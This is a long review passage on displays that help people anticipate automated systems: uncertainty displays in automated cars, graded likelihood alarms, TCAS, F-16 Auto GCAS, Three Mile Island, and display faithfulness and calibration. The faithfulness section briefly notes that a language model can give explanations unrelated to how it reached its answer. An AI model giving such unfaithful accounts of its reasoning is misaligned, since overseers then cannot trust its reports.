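In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) tested whether drivers watching a video would notice a continuous display right beside it. The 215 participants sat in a simulator showing film of a 14-minute drive and had to stay ready to take over. Meanwhile, short documentaries played on a simulated head-up display, which appears to float in the driver's view of the road.

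To estimate how uncertain an automated car would be at each moment, the researchers asked 18 experts to watch the film and rate the situation continuously with a mouse wheel, then averaged the ratings. One group of participants saw this average as a set of bars on either side of the video. The bars grew and changed from green through yellow to red. For a second group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever the average passed a threshold, while the soundtrack continued. A third group had both displays, and a fourth had only the video.

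| Group | Average time looking at the video area |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| Bars | 512 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s |

The bars did not reduce the time people spent looking at the video. People who had the bars looked slightly longer than the video-only group, although chance could easily explain the difference. Interruptions reduced viewing time by about 100 seconds. Gerber and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the periods in which the video was playing for everyone, so the missing picture was not the only reason for the drop. The interruptions had also taught people to keep checking the road.

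This experiment comes unusually close to testing the display's form alone, because the bars and the interruptions used the same number. The bars showed it continuously, while the interruptions were triggered at a single threshold. The match isn't perfect, since the interruptions also took away what people wanted to watch. The experiment also didn't measure takeovers, so the result is about attention, not safe driving. Still, it casts serious doubt on the view that drivers will use a moving bar simply because it is there.

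Adding bars to the interruptions may have helped a little. When a pedestrian threatened to step into the road, the group with both looked up sooner than the group with interruptions alone. Perhaps people had more reason to watch the bars once they knew that a full bar would interrupt their video.

The chime in Iowa fits this pattern, as does the sound in Seppelt and Lee's combined display. An abrupt signal has to draw drivers' attention before they can learn from the continuous part of the display.

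### Expecting trouble without knowing when

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put an animated heartbeat on the dashboard of an automated car, with a number beside it. The pulse sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog, which interferes with the sensors of real automated cars, reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to 90. The fog had four levels, so the display changed in steps, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

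The 34 participants did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway drive. Only half of them had the heartbeat display. Near the end, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before a collision.

Drivers with the heartbeat did not take over significantly sooner (2.1 seconds versus 2.4), but they drove better once they had control. At their closest, they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the experimenters froze the simulation earlier in the drive. They probably avoided the stopped vehicle more smoothly because they already knew where the other cars were.

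All the drivers could see the fog, but as it thickened, only those with the heartbeat display reported less trust, spent more time looking at the road and slowed down on the tablet task. The others carried on as before, apparently without realizing that the fog impaired the car's sensors.

Drivers could not use the heartbeat to predict the takeover request, because it had already been at its maximum for 40 seconds when the request came and did not change just beforehand. They could expect trouble but could not tell what form it would take or when it would come. This does not meet the strict definition of anticipation, although it was enough to make them safer.

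Drivers seem to do even better when they can also see signs outside the car that a failure is coming. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared a reliability display with numbered levels to a takeover request issued six seconds before each failure. Both improved takeovers compared with no display. When there were such signs, drivers with the reliability display appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly than drivers who got the request.

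*Adding visual contextual information to continuous sonification feedback about low-reliability situations* likewise reports that drivers' takeover decisions depended on whether the surroundings contained cues and hazards. This could also help explain Seppelt and Lee's results. In traffic, a driver who saw the triangle grow could look up and see the brake lights. In rain, the radar failed without any visible change in the car ahead, so the driver could not confirm what the display showed by looking at the road.

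### Showing where the car plans to go

These displays all show how well the automation is handling the situation. A car can also show its plan, for instance by drawing its intended path on the road ahead. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online tests of this from Ulm University in Germany.

In the first, 280 people each watched a two-minute simulated drive through a city. Twelve groups saw predicted paths, drawn in various shapes, some with colours or fading to show uncertainty. A thirteenth group saw no paths. None of the twelve groups differed significantly from the thirteenth in trust, mental workload or perceived safety. With only about 20 people in each group, the researchers could have missed small effects.

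The second study showed 238 new participants nearly seven minutes of film from a real road. The film had coloured lines for the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Blue stood for high certainty and red for low. People who saw the car's path trusted the car slightly more (3.71 compared with 3.41 on a five-point scale) and found it slightly clearer what the car would do next (5.10 compared with 4.90). The lines did not add to mental workload.

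This study is weak evidence that continuous displays help drivers anticipate the limits of automation. Participants rated how clear the car's next action was but were not asked to predict it. A researcher also drove the filmed car by hand, and software calculated the "planned" path afterwards, so the line showed the path an automated car would have planned, not a plan that was steering this car. The abstract states that showing the predicted paths of other vehicles improved perceived safety, but the paper's tests of perceived safety found no significant differences.

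Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, ran a harder test of similar displays. Each of 48 drivers faced six silent failures, in which there was no alarm and the driver had to spot the error. One group saw coloured boxes around every object the car had detected, a second saw a green line for the path the car planned over the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the green line might run straight through the pedestrian.

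Drivers who saw only the boxes reported the best awareness of the situation. Reported awareness was lower when the display also showed the path, possibly because there was more to read. But the path raised trust by about 16 points on its own and 21 with the boxes, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91.

That increase in trust is worrying because drivers gave each rating after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Displaying a planned path can make a car look competent when the plan is wrong and drivers should trust it less.

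None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers did so in about 85% of the failures. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness, which predicted timely takeovers. However, with 12 drivers in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Its drivers did far better than those in Iowa, probably in part because they had practised handling a silent failure beforehand.

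### Describing the car or the driver's job

A display can also show what the driver has to do instead of how confident the car is. *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (2022) compares the two approaches in online simulated drives. Some participants saw how reliable the automation was at each moment and had to work out their own task from that. Others saw their task and the other activities they could safely do. Either version could include advance information, such as the time until the next mode change, what the new mode would be and the reason for the change.

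Advance information helped people understand what was about to change without overloading them or making them rely too much on the car. Displays that combined advance information with reliability information were the easiest to understand and use.

Participants preferred to work out their own task instead of having the car state it. This may have been because an instruction such as "watch the road" gives no reason, so a driver cannot tell whether they will need to watch for ten seconds or ten minutes. However, participants were thinking aloud with an experimenter present, which encourages careful reasoning. A driver who has just looked up from a film might well prefer the instruction.

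Much of this advance information is discrete, including the name of the next mode and any reason given. Only the remaining time varies smoothly. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025; a different Kunze) also reports benefits from an early discrete signal. In its online simulation, 60 participants rated takeovers with and without a preparatory alert before the request. With the alert, they felt better prepared, better understood why they had to take over, and found it modestly easier to switch from another task. These ratings don't measure driving performance, but they suggest that drivers value the extra time with or without a continuous display.

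### Effort, distraction and comfort

Any display that people have to check takes attention from something else. In the fog experiment by Kunze and colleagues, drivers spent 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the heartbeat display. They reported more effort than the other group and said they disliked having to monitor the display constantly. They also completed fewer search tasks, even when the air was clear and the heartbeat was at its slowest.

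Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what the driver is supposed to be doing. If the driver is allowed to read or watch a film, a display that needs checking every few seconds removes much of the reason for having the automation. If the driver has to supervise the car anyway, neglecting the tablet task doesn't matter, but looking at the heartbeat on the dashboard takes time the driver could spend watching the traffic.

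Kunze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Helldin and others, in which seven dashboard bars showed how well the car could drive itself. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without them, yet took over faster. They seem to have used the bars to decide when it was safe to look away. This is the strongest argument for a continuous display in a car, because the driver gains both free time and readiness. But relying on the bars this way is dangerous if the car can fail while they are full.

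The effect on trust varies as well. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts Helldin's bars, which lowered trust, with an experiment by Beller and others, in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty raised it. Drivers may find such a symbol reassuring and a gauge unsettling, but the two studies also differed in their situations and in how often the uncertainty appeared. The paper also cites an experiment in which showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental workload, unlike in Colley's studies.

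Discomfort is a poor reason to reject a display. The Iowa drivers with only a road symbol were the most comfortable, even though their car was failing about every five minutes. A manufacturer that chose displays by customer satisfaction might well pick the symbol. Still, drivers who find a display tiring may switch it off or stop looking at it, and it would no longer protect them.

Kunze and colleagues recommend moving the information to the edge of the driver's vision, and they later tested a strip of light and a vibrating seat. The video experiment by Gerber and colleagues suggests that position alone won't be enough, since people could already see the bars without looking away from the film. The interruptions worked better and, according to Gerber and colleagues, didn't make the system less usable.

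## How finely should a warning before action be graded?

Graded displays, with three or more steps, fall between a single warning lamp and a smooth bar. Alarm researchers have compared different numbers of steps, mostly in laboratory versions of control rooms, cockpits and security checkpoints. In nearly all of these experiments, the machine only gives advice, and a person decides whether to act on it.

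### Why most alarms are false

*Signal detection theory* deals with any detector, human or machine, that has to decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there. For example, a scanner that looks for weapons in luggage scores a *hit* when it flags a bag containing a weapon and a *miss* when it lets one through. Flagging a harmless bag is a *false alarm*, and passing one is a *correct rejection*.

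The scanner gives each bag a suspicion score. Bags with weapons tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap because a hairdryer can look like a pistol. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the groups are, and the threshold is the score at which the scanner flags a bag. Better sensitivity requires a better scanner. Moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, or the reverse. The usual measure of sensitivity is

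d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A detector that guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose the scanner flags 95% of weapons and 10% of harmless bags. Its d′ is 1.64 + 1.28, or about 2.9, which is very good. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of targets in airport baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1%. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, then in 100,000 bags the scanner flags 95 of the 100 weapons and 9,990 harmless bags, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. If 30% of the bags contained weapons, about 80% of its alarms would be true.

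Clark and Bustamante (2008) point out in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* that designers can't change how rare the danger is. Designers also tend to set alarm thresholds low, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. People then learn that most alarms are false and start to ignore them, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

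A *likelihood alarm* adds at least one more threshold, so that strong evidence triggers a different message from weak evidence. In the luggage example, the designers could use "alarm" for scores that only 0.1% of harmless bags reach, and "warning" for the other flagged bags. If the scores follow bell curves and sensitivity stays the same, about 44 of the 100 weapons would reach the higher threshold.

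| Message | Weapons | Harmless bags | Share of messages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Split system: "alarm" | 44 | 100 | 31% |
| Split system: "warning" | 51 | 9,890 | 0.5% |

Both systems miss the same five weapons. The split picks out 144 bags that staff should open at once, and still gives them the weaker evidence about the other 51 weapons. Raising the single threshold would have produced the same 144 alarms but no warning about the 51. Whether the warnings help depends on what staff do with nearly 10,000 of them, almost all false.

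### The first likelihood alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Participants performed a tracking task while monitoring a display of four numbers for a "signal". An automated monitor helped them, with a simple on-off alarm in some conditions and four levels, from silence to "urgent signal", in others. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks and did not necessarily demand more of it.

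That conclusion rested on only four participants. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, also describes the benefit more narrowly, reporting that the type of alarm did not affect tracking and that the likelihood alarm improved detection only when the tracking was hard.

Later experiments in simulated cockpits supported the idea that graded alarms help busy people most. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people with likelihood information may respond to fewer alarms overall but are better at picking out the true ones. The effect was clearest under a high workload.

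Clark and Bustamante then varied the probability of an engine malfunction. Their 40 students kept a simulated aircraft level and managed its fuel while an alarm system monitored the engines. When an alarm sounded, they could ignore it or acknowledge it and see more information about the engine. The likelihood alarm improved the accuracy of these decisions, especially when the probability of a malfunction was 10% rather than 90%. This fits the luggage arithmetic, since a second threshold is most useful when there are many false alarms to sort out. The likelihood alarm did not make students more or less inclined to respond overall.

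### Two, three or four stages

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) directly compared alarms with different numbers of stages. In the experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They calculated how much of each chemical to order while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. After each check, they had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair". They could not inspect the container, so the alarm was their only information about it. An unnecessary repair or a missed fault each lost them two points.

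Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. All three alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged 68 containers, but divided those 68 differently. The numbers of faulty containers below follow from the shares of true alerts the experimenters set.

| System | Message | Times shown | Faulty containers | Times students clicked "repair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three stages | red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
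| Three stages | yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four stages | red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Four stages | amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Four stages | yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages and the most with two. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults, which would matter more in a real plant, did not differ significantly between the systems.

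The students with two stages could not tell the 43% of their alarms that were true from the rest. People in this position often respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, a habit called *probability matching*. This is a poor strategy, because people who act on a random 43% of these alarms will be wrong about 49% of them, 6 percentage points more than if they ignored them all. Extra stages help by replacing one doubtful message with some that people can nearly always obey and others that they can nearly always ignore.

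### Do people turn four stages back into two?

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that students with the four-stage system acted on most red and amber messages but on only one yellow message in 34, so they treated yellow much like green. The students might have been using only the middle threshold, in which case a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold would have worked as well.

The table above shows why this would have been sensible. A student with three stages who acted only on red would make two unnecessary repairs and miss 16 faults, including the one the system missed, for a total of 18 errors. With four stages, acting only on red gives the same result, and acting on red and amber gives 11 unnecessary repairs and seven missed faults, also 18 errors. The fourth stage therefore could not lower the total for someone who already used the third stage perfectly, but it may have helped real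 students by making a good strategy easier to see.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested the suspicion in *Do we really need more stages* by adding the missing comparison, a two-stage alarm set at the middle threshold of the four-stage system. About 69% of the two-stage system's alarms were true. They analysed results from 59 students, who did much the same job at the same simulated plant.

Students who used the high-threshold alarm made the best decisions and missed the fewest faults, even though that alarm left more faults unflagged than any other system. They all obeyed it, so they all made the same number of errors. The other systems flagged nearly every fault, but their users ignored so many true alerts that they missed more faults.

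The suspicion that people collapse stages was largely right. Of the 14 students with four stages, ten ignored almost all the yellow warnings, and at least half treated amber the same as red. Four stages still led to significantly better decisions than the ordinary low-threshold alarm, while three stages did not. The difference between three and four stages was not significant this time. Zirk and colleagues also cite a 1991 experiment by Shurtleff, in which systems with four, six and eight stages did not differ significantly.

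It would be rash to conclude that designers should just raise their thresholds. Zirk and colleagues themselves doubt that manufacturers would build an alarm that misses dangers by design, since they could be held responsible for the consequences. The result also depends on the scoring, which made a missed fault no worse than a needless repair. In general, acting on an alert is worthwhile if

share of alerts that are true > F / (F + M)

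where F is the cost of responding to a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. When the costs are equal, the right-hand side is 50%, and ignoring a yellow warning that is true 18% of the time is correct. If a miss is ten times as bad, the right-hand side drops to 9%, and people should act on yellow too. With the numbers in the table, acting on all 68 alerts would then cost 49 units (39 needless repairs and one miss), whereas obeying a high-threshold alarm would cost 81 (11 needless repairs and seven misses).

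The students also had only two possible responses, to repair the container or leave it alone. A third message is more useful when there is a third possible response. In an earlier experiment with the same plant, Wiczorek and Manzey let some students open a picture of each container's raw data before deciding. Those with three stages checked 92% of the warnings but acted on 63% of the alarms without checking. Those with two stages checked 92% of all their alarms. Both groups made similarly few errors, but the students with three stages completed more of their other work because the extra stage showed them which alerts were worth the time to check.

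This suggests using about as many stages as there are different things for the observer to do. If the observer can ignore the warning, check or act, there would be three stages.

### When people can see the evidence

Luggage screeners can check every alert against the X-ray image. Rieger, Marx and Manzey (2025) tested likelihood alarms in a search task with rare targets. People found more targets than they did with a two-stage aid, without raising more false alarms. In the chemical plant study, the extra stages had reduced needless repairs but not misses. The search task was also closer to the conditions in which real alarms operate. Its results may have been better because people could search again after an uncertain message, whereas the students at the plant could only guess.

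A later X-ray study suggests the opposite. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) asked graduate students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in images of bags, with an automated aid that labelled each image. The two-stage version of the aid used the labels "danger" and "safe", and the likelihood version added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. Each participant knew whether their aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

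The two forms did not differ significantly with the 70% and 80% aids. People using the 90% aid did worse with the likelihood form. Their average d′ was 1.87, while the aid alone would have achieved 2.56. They could have matched the aid by treating "warning" as "danger" and "possible safe" as "safe", so the extra labels seem to have led them to overrule good advice. Zhou argues that fine distinctions add little when the system is nearly always right, and that they create more chances for confusion.

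The study is too small to settle this. It has 18 valid datasets, six for each level of reliability, so one or two confused people could have produced the drop. The paper also reports recruiting 21 people and excluding one, which leaves two unaccounted for. The excluded participant was removed for being less accurate than the aid, which is an odd reason because the study reports that an entire group fell below the aid's sensitivity. Forbidden items appeared in 30% of the images, a far higher share than at a real checkpoint. Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems, but the experiment found no significant advantage for likelihood alarms in those systems.

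Colcombe's experiments are a more serious challenge to likelihood alarms because they tested the main argument for these alarms, which is that a pilot who knows an alert is not urgent should be able to finish the current task before turning to it. In each of four experiments, 12 pilots watched a simulated cockpit display of nearby aircraft and picked out any that would come within three nautical miles. In the first two, they also kept a cursor on target with a joystick, and in the other two they did calculations.

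The two-stage alert turned the display's border red or repeated the word "conflict". The likelihood version added an amber border, or the word "traffic", for aircraft that the system expected to pass three or four miles away. Pilots took longer to respond to these middle alerts. In the second experiment they averaged 12.9 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for the same aircraft with the two-stage alert. But their tracking was no better, so the extra time did not help them.

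None of the four experiments found that likelihood alerts improved the other task. In the first, tracking error was about 7% higher with them. In the fourth, pilots took 8.4 seconds to respond to conflicts, compared with 7.1 seconds with the two-stage alert. The only clear gain was in the third experiment, where pilots detected conflicts more accurately with likelihood alerts when the alerts were spoken.

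Colcombe suggests that the decision was too simple for likelihood information to help. The amber alert was also a poor guide to action because half of the aircraft that triggered it needed no response, so a pilot still had to study the display each time. A yellow warning at the chemical plant, by contrast, gave students good reason to do nothing.

Colcombe's work also shows that the advantage of a high threshold depends on whether people can see the evidence. The second experiment used a lower alert threshold than the first, which raised the ratio of false alarms to misses from 1:1 to 4:1. Its pilots detected conflicts much more accurately, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. The tracking result comes from the dissertation's detailed results; its abstract states the opposite. The two experiments used different pilots, which could explain some of the gain. Still, it makes sense that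 false alarms did less harm here than at the chemical plant, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft can dismiss a false alarm, and one who trusts the system to miss very little can stop watching the display between alerts.

### Judging an alarm and predicting a machine

The experiments above scored people on whether they could tell if an alarm was true, meaning that the container was faulty or the other aircraft was too close. Predicting what a machine will do is a different task, because the prediction has to be scored against the machine's behaviour, including its mistakes.

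A car may still brake after a false alarm, as when it mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road is right to judge the alarm false, but the braking will surprise them if they conclude that nothing will happen.

The same signal can therefore be much more useful for one task than for the other. Suppose a car's caution light comes on 100 times in a year, with a real hazard on five of those occasions and braking on 40. A driver who treats the light as a hazard alarm will learn to ignore it, because it is right only 5% of the time. But it correctly predicts braking 40% of the time, which is useful to anyone who needs to steady a drink.

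The finding that people reduce four stages to two doesn't show that they would ignore the extra stages when predicting. The students at the chemical plant had only two buttons to choose from and no reason to care about the difference between yellow and green. Someone waiting for a machine to act has a reason to care, because each step shows that the action is closer. The alarm experiments can't show how well people would use that information, since in most of them the machine never acted. Zhou did include a version of the aid that acted, by hiding the bags it classified as safe, but compared only how much people trusted it.

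### Advisories before a climb or descent

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that gives pilots staged warnings before an action. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each could reach its closest point, essentially by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds left. At about that point, at high altitude, TCAS issues a *traffic advisory*, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the two are still converging when about 35 seconds remain, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Near the ground, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together, both advisories come later.

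The stages call for different responses, as the rule above recommends. Pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but should follow a resolution advisory promptly. A single threshold would either cause many needless climbs or give crews no time to prepare.

On most airliners, the traffic advisory prepares pilots to fly the manoeuvre themselves. The autopilot can fly it on some Airbus aircraft, where the advisory helps the crew anticipate what the autopilot will do, about 13 seconds ahead in the example.

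A TCAS traffic advisory is an incomplete prediction of the instruction that may follow. Many advisories lead to no instruction, because one of the aircraft levels off or turns away. The advisory also doesn't show whether the aircraft will climb or descend. TCAS chooses the direction when it issues the instruction, and coordinates with the other aircraft's system so that the two don't both climb. Until then, no display could reliably show the direction.

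### Chevrons that close before a pull-up

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When that path's clearance above the ground shrinks to a set margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

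Fighter pilots dive towards the ground and fly through valleys on purpose, so a cautious threshold would interrupt them constantly. To avoid these false alarms, the designers chose what signal detection theory calls a high threshold, and the system waits until almost the last moment. This is less dangerous here than in luggage screening because the danger grows over time. If the pilot does nothing, an aircraft that is not yet close enough to trigger the system will be a second later, so the system acts later but does not necessarily miss the danger.

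Waiting leaves pilots little time to anticipate the recovery. For those last seconds, the system has a continuous display. Two arrowhead-shaped chevrons, pointing at each other, appear on the head-up display in the pilot's view of the outside world. They reportedly move closer together as the recovery approaches and meet when it begins.

This is close to the moving point that Beggs and Tucker propose. Unlike many of the displays tested in cars, it doesn't require pilots to remember a threshold, because the recovery starts when the chevrons meet. Pilots also don't need to look away from the view ahead. If the gap between the chevrons represents time remaining, it will shrink steadily while the aircraft keeps to the same path, so it is easier to extrapolate than a belief that changes at a varying rate. The gap will close faster if the pilot pushes the nose down further.

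An alert pilot can use the chevrons to prevent the recovery as well as to expect it. A pilot flying low deliberately can see that the system is about to step in, and can ease the nose up before it does. A single warning a few seconds before the recovery would also give the pilot that chance, but it wouldn't show whether a small correction had been enough. The chevrons should show this by moving apart again.

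The chevrons can't help a pilot who has blacked out from the force of a hard turn, which is one of the main situations the system exists for. They also can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the system's data. If the stored map doesn't include a new radio mast, the chevrons will stay apart as the aircraft flies towards it. The display would accurately show that the system was not going to pull up, even though the mast was in the way.

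Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots who fly with Auto GCAS about how far they trust it. They found that pilots generally accepted and trusted the system, partly because of its reputation. Field studies like these have an advantage over the laboratory work because the participants are professionals whose lives may depend on the machine. But a pilot can trust the system without being able to tell when it will next take over.

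## What happens when the display does not match the system's real state?

When an F-16's stored map lacks a radio mast, the pilot's display matches the system's state but not the world. A display can also misrepresent the system's state. The table uses a car with an automatic brake to show four ways an observer can end up with a false belief.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The display shows a command and not its result | The "braking" lamp lights when the computer sends the signal to brake, but a fault keeps the brakes off |
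| It shows a quantity the decision does not use | The bar shows distance, but the brake acts on distance and closing speed |
| It is late or frozen | The bar stays at 40% after a cable fails, while the computer's belief keeps rising |
| It accurately shows a wrong belief | The bar is almost empty because the camera has not detected a cyclist |

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The best-known light that showed only a command was at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in a reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened automatically to lower it. But the valve stayed open when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it.

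During the accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed that a valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The valve was still open, and the leak went on for more than two hours because the operators did not heed other signs of it.

Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically. The operators were used to keeping the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a set level, and they feared the system was filling up completely. They cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which uncovered much of the reactor core and severely damaged it.

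The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators at Three Mile Island, as did the light. In 1977, a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the level in the pressurizer had risen while the pressure fell. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its operators closed another valve to stop the leak about 20 minutes later. The incident showed that a high level in the pressurizer does not prove that the reactor has enough water, but nobody passed this lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

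The light was one of several causes of the accident. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps. The commission also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly designed control room.

A continuous display driven by the closing signal would have failed in the same way. Its needle could have moved smoothly from "open" to "closed" while the valve stayed open. The operators lacked a measurement of the valve's position.

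The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records the remedy, which was to require plants to show the positions of these valves in the control room by measuring either the position itself or the flow. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe. Steam flowing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a closed one, so the sensor can detect a leak whatever command the valve has received.

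Commands are still worth displaying because they let observers anticipate an action before a sensor can confirm its result. Displaying both commands and sensor readings also shows when they disagree. At Three Mile Island, operators would have been unlikely to misread a panel that showed "close signal sent" beside "steam flowing" for the relief valve.

### A bar that follows the wrong quantity

The fault in the bar that shows only distance is harder to notice, because the bar can look right for months. Suppose engineers test the car by driving it towards a stopped van at 50 kilometres per hour. The car brakes 30 metres from the van on every run, so the bar always shows the same reading when braking starts, and the engineers conclude that the bar works. At higher speeds the car starts braking from farther away, which surprises a driver who has learned to expect it at 30 metres.

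A better test would vary the speed and record the bar's reading at the start of each intervention. If the bar shows the number that triggers the brake, and the threshold is fixed, those readings should all be the same. If they are scattered, something the bar leaves out is affecting the decision.

Beggs and Tucker ask for *faithfulness*, meaning that a picture should show how the system really functions and should not hide important properties. Faithfulness requires more than accuracy, since the distance bar shows distance accurately but is still unfaithful. Written explanations can also be unfaithful, as when a language model gives a reason that had no influence on its answer.

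### Late and frozen displays

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and a computer printer listed them for the operators. The printer fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, losing some of the information.

Much shorter delays matter when a display shows how close a car is to braking. A bar that runs three seconds late is still below the threshold when the car brakes, as is a bar that averages recent readings. During a steady rise, the late bar moves at the correct speed, so observers cannot detect the delay from its movement.

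A frozen bar could be easier to notice than a frozen label, because a live bar usually jitters a little. The word "monitoring" may correctly stay on a dashboard for an hour, so a driver has no reason to suspect that it has stopped updating. If the bar is smoothed, the jitter disappears and a frozen reading looks like a steady one, as it did with Seppelt and Lee's yellow shape in the rain.

Designers can easily help observers notice when a display is showing old data. They can add a small mark that moves only when new data arrive, or they can blank the display when the data are too old, which makes the lack of current information obvious.

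### What should a displayed 80% mean?

Even a current, accurate display of the system's belief can mislead people if the number the system uses is too high or too low.

A percentage has to be the chance of a particular event. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses rain as an example. If a forecaster is well *calibrated*, it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. If it rains on only 70% of the days with a 90% forecast, the forecaster is overconfident.

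To check calibration, an engineer groups past cases by the displayed number and counts how often the event happened in each group. Suppose a security program displays the chance that a thief is using an account, and staff later find out the truth about 1,000 logins. These figures are invented:

| Displayed chance of a thief | Logins | Thieves | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 220 | 55% | 5 points |
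| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 15 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

A graph of the actual share against the displayed chance is called a *reliability diagram*. A perfectly calibrated program's points lie on the diagonal, while this program's points fall below it, increasingly so at the top. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group:

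ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |actual share − displayed chance|

Here that gives 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 20, or 10 percentage points.

If the program locks accounts at 80% or higher, it locks 300. From the displayed numbers, staff would expect about 50 of those to belong to innocent users (40 from the 80% group and 10 from the 90% group), but 100 actually do.

Yet the same staff could anticipate every lock perfectly, because the program does act when the display reaches 80%. Calibration matters when they have to decide whether to allow a lock. If designers correct the display so that it shows 65% when the program's own number is 80%, they must also move the threshold mark to 65%. Otherwise staff will see an account locked when the display seems well below the threshold.

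Checking calibration takes many cases. If a perfectly calibrated program showed 80% for 20 logins, there would be a 9% chance or so that 13 or fewer were thieves. If it showed 80% for 200 logins, 130 or fewer would almost never be thieves by chance. Good calibration alone also doesn't make a display useful. A program that showed 60% for every login in the table would be perfectly calibrated, since 600 of the 1,000 were thieves, but staff could not use it to tell which logins were more likely to be thieves.

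Systems that intervene are harder to check, because the intervention changes the outcome. If a car brakes at an estimated collision risk of 0.9 and doesn't crash, nobody knows whether it would have crashed without braking. Engineers would have to replay the recorded scene in a simulation with the brakes left off.

### What accurate confidence is worth

Showing experts an automated aid's confidence in each case can help them a good deal. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an automated aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw continually updated information about its confidence.

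Pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The comparison group had no case-by-case information, so the benefit may have come from having any such information, and the experiment does not test continuous displays against labels.

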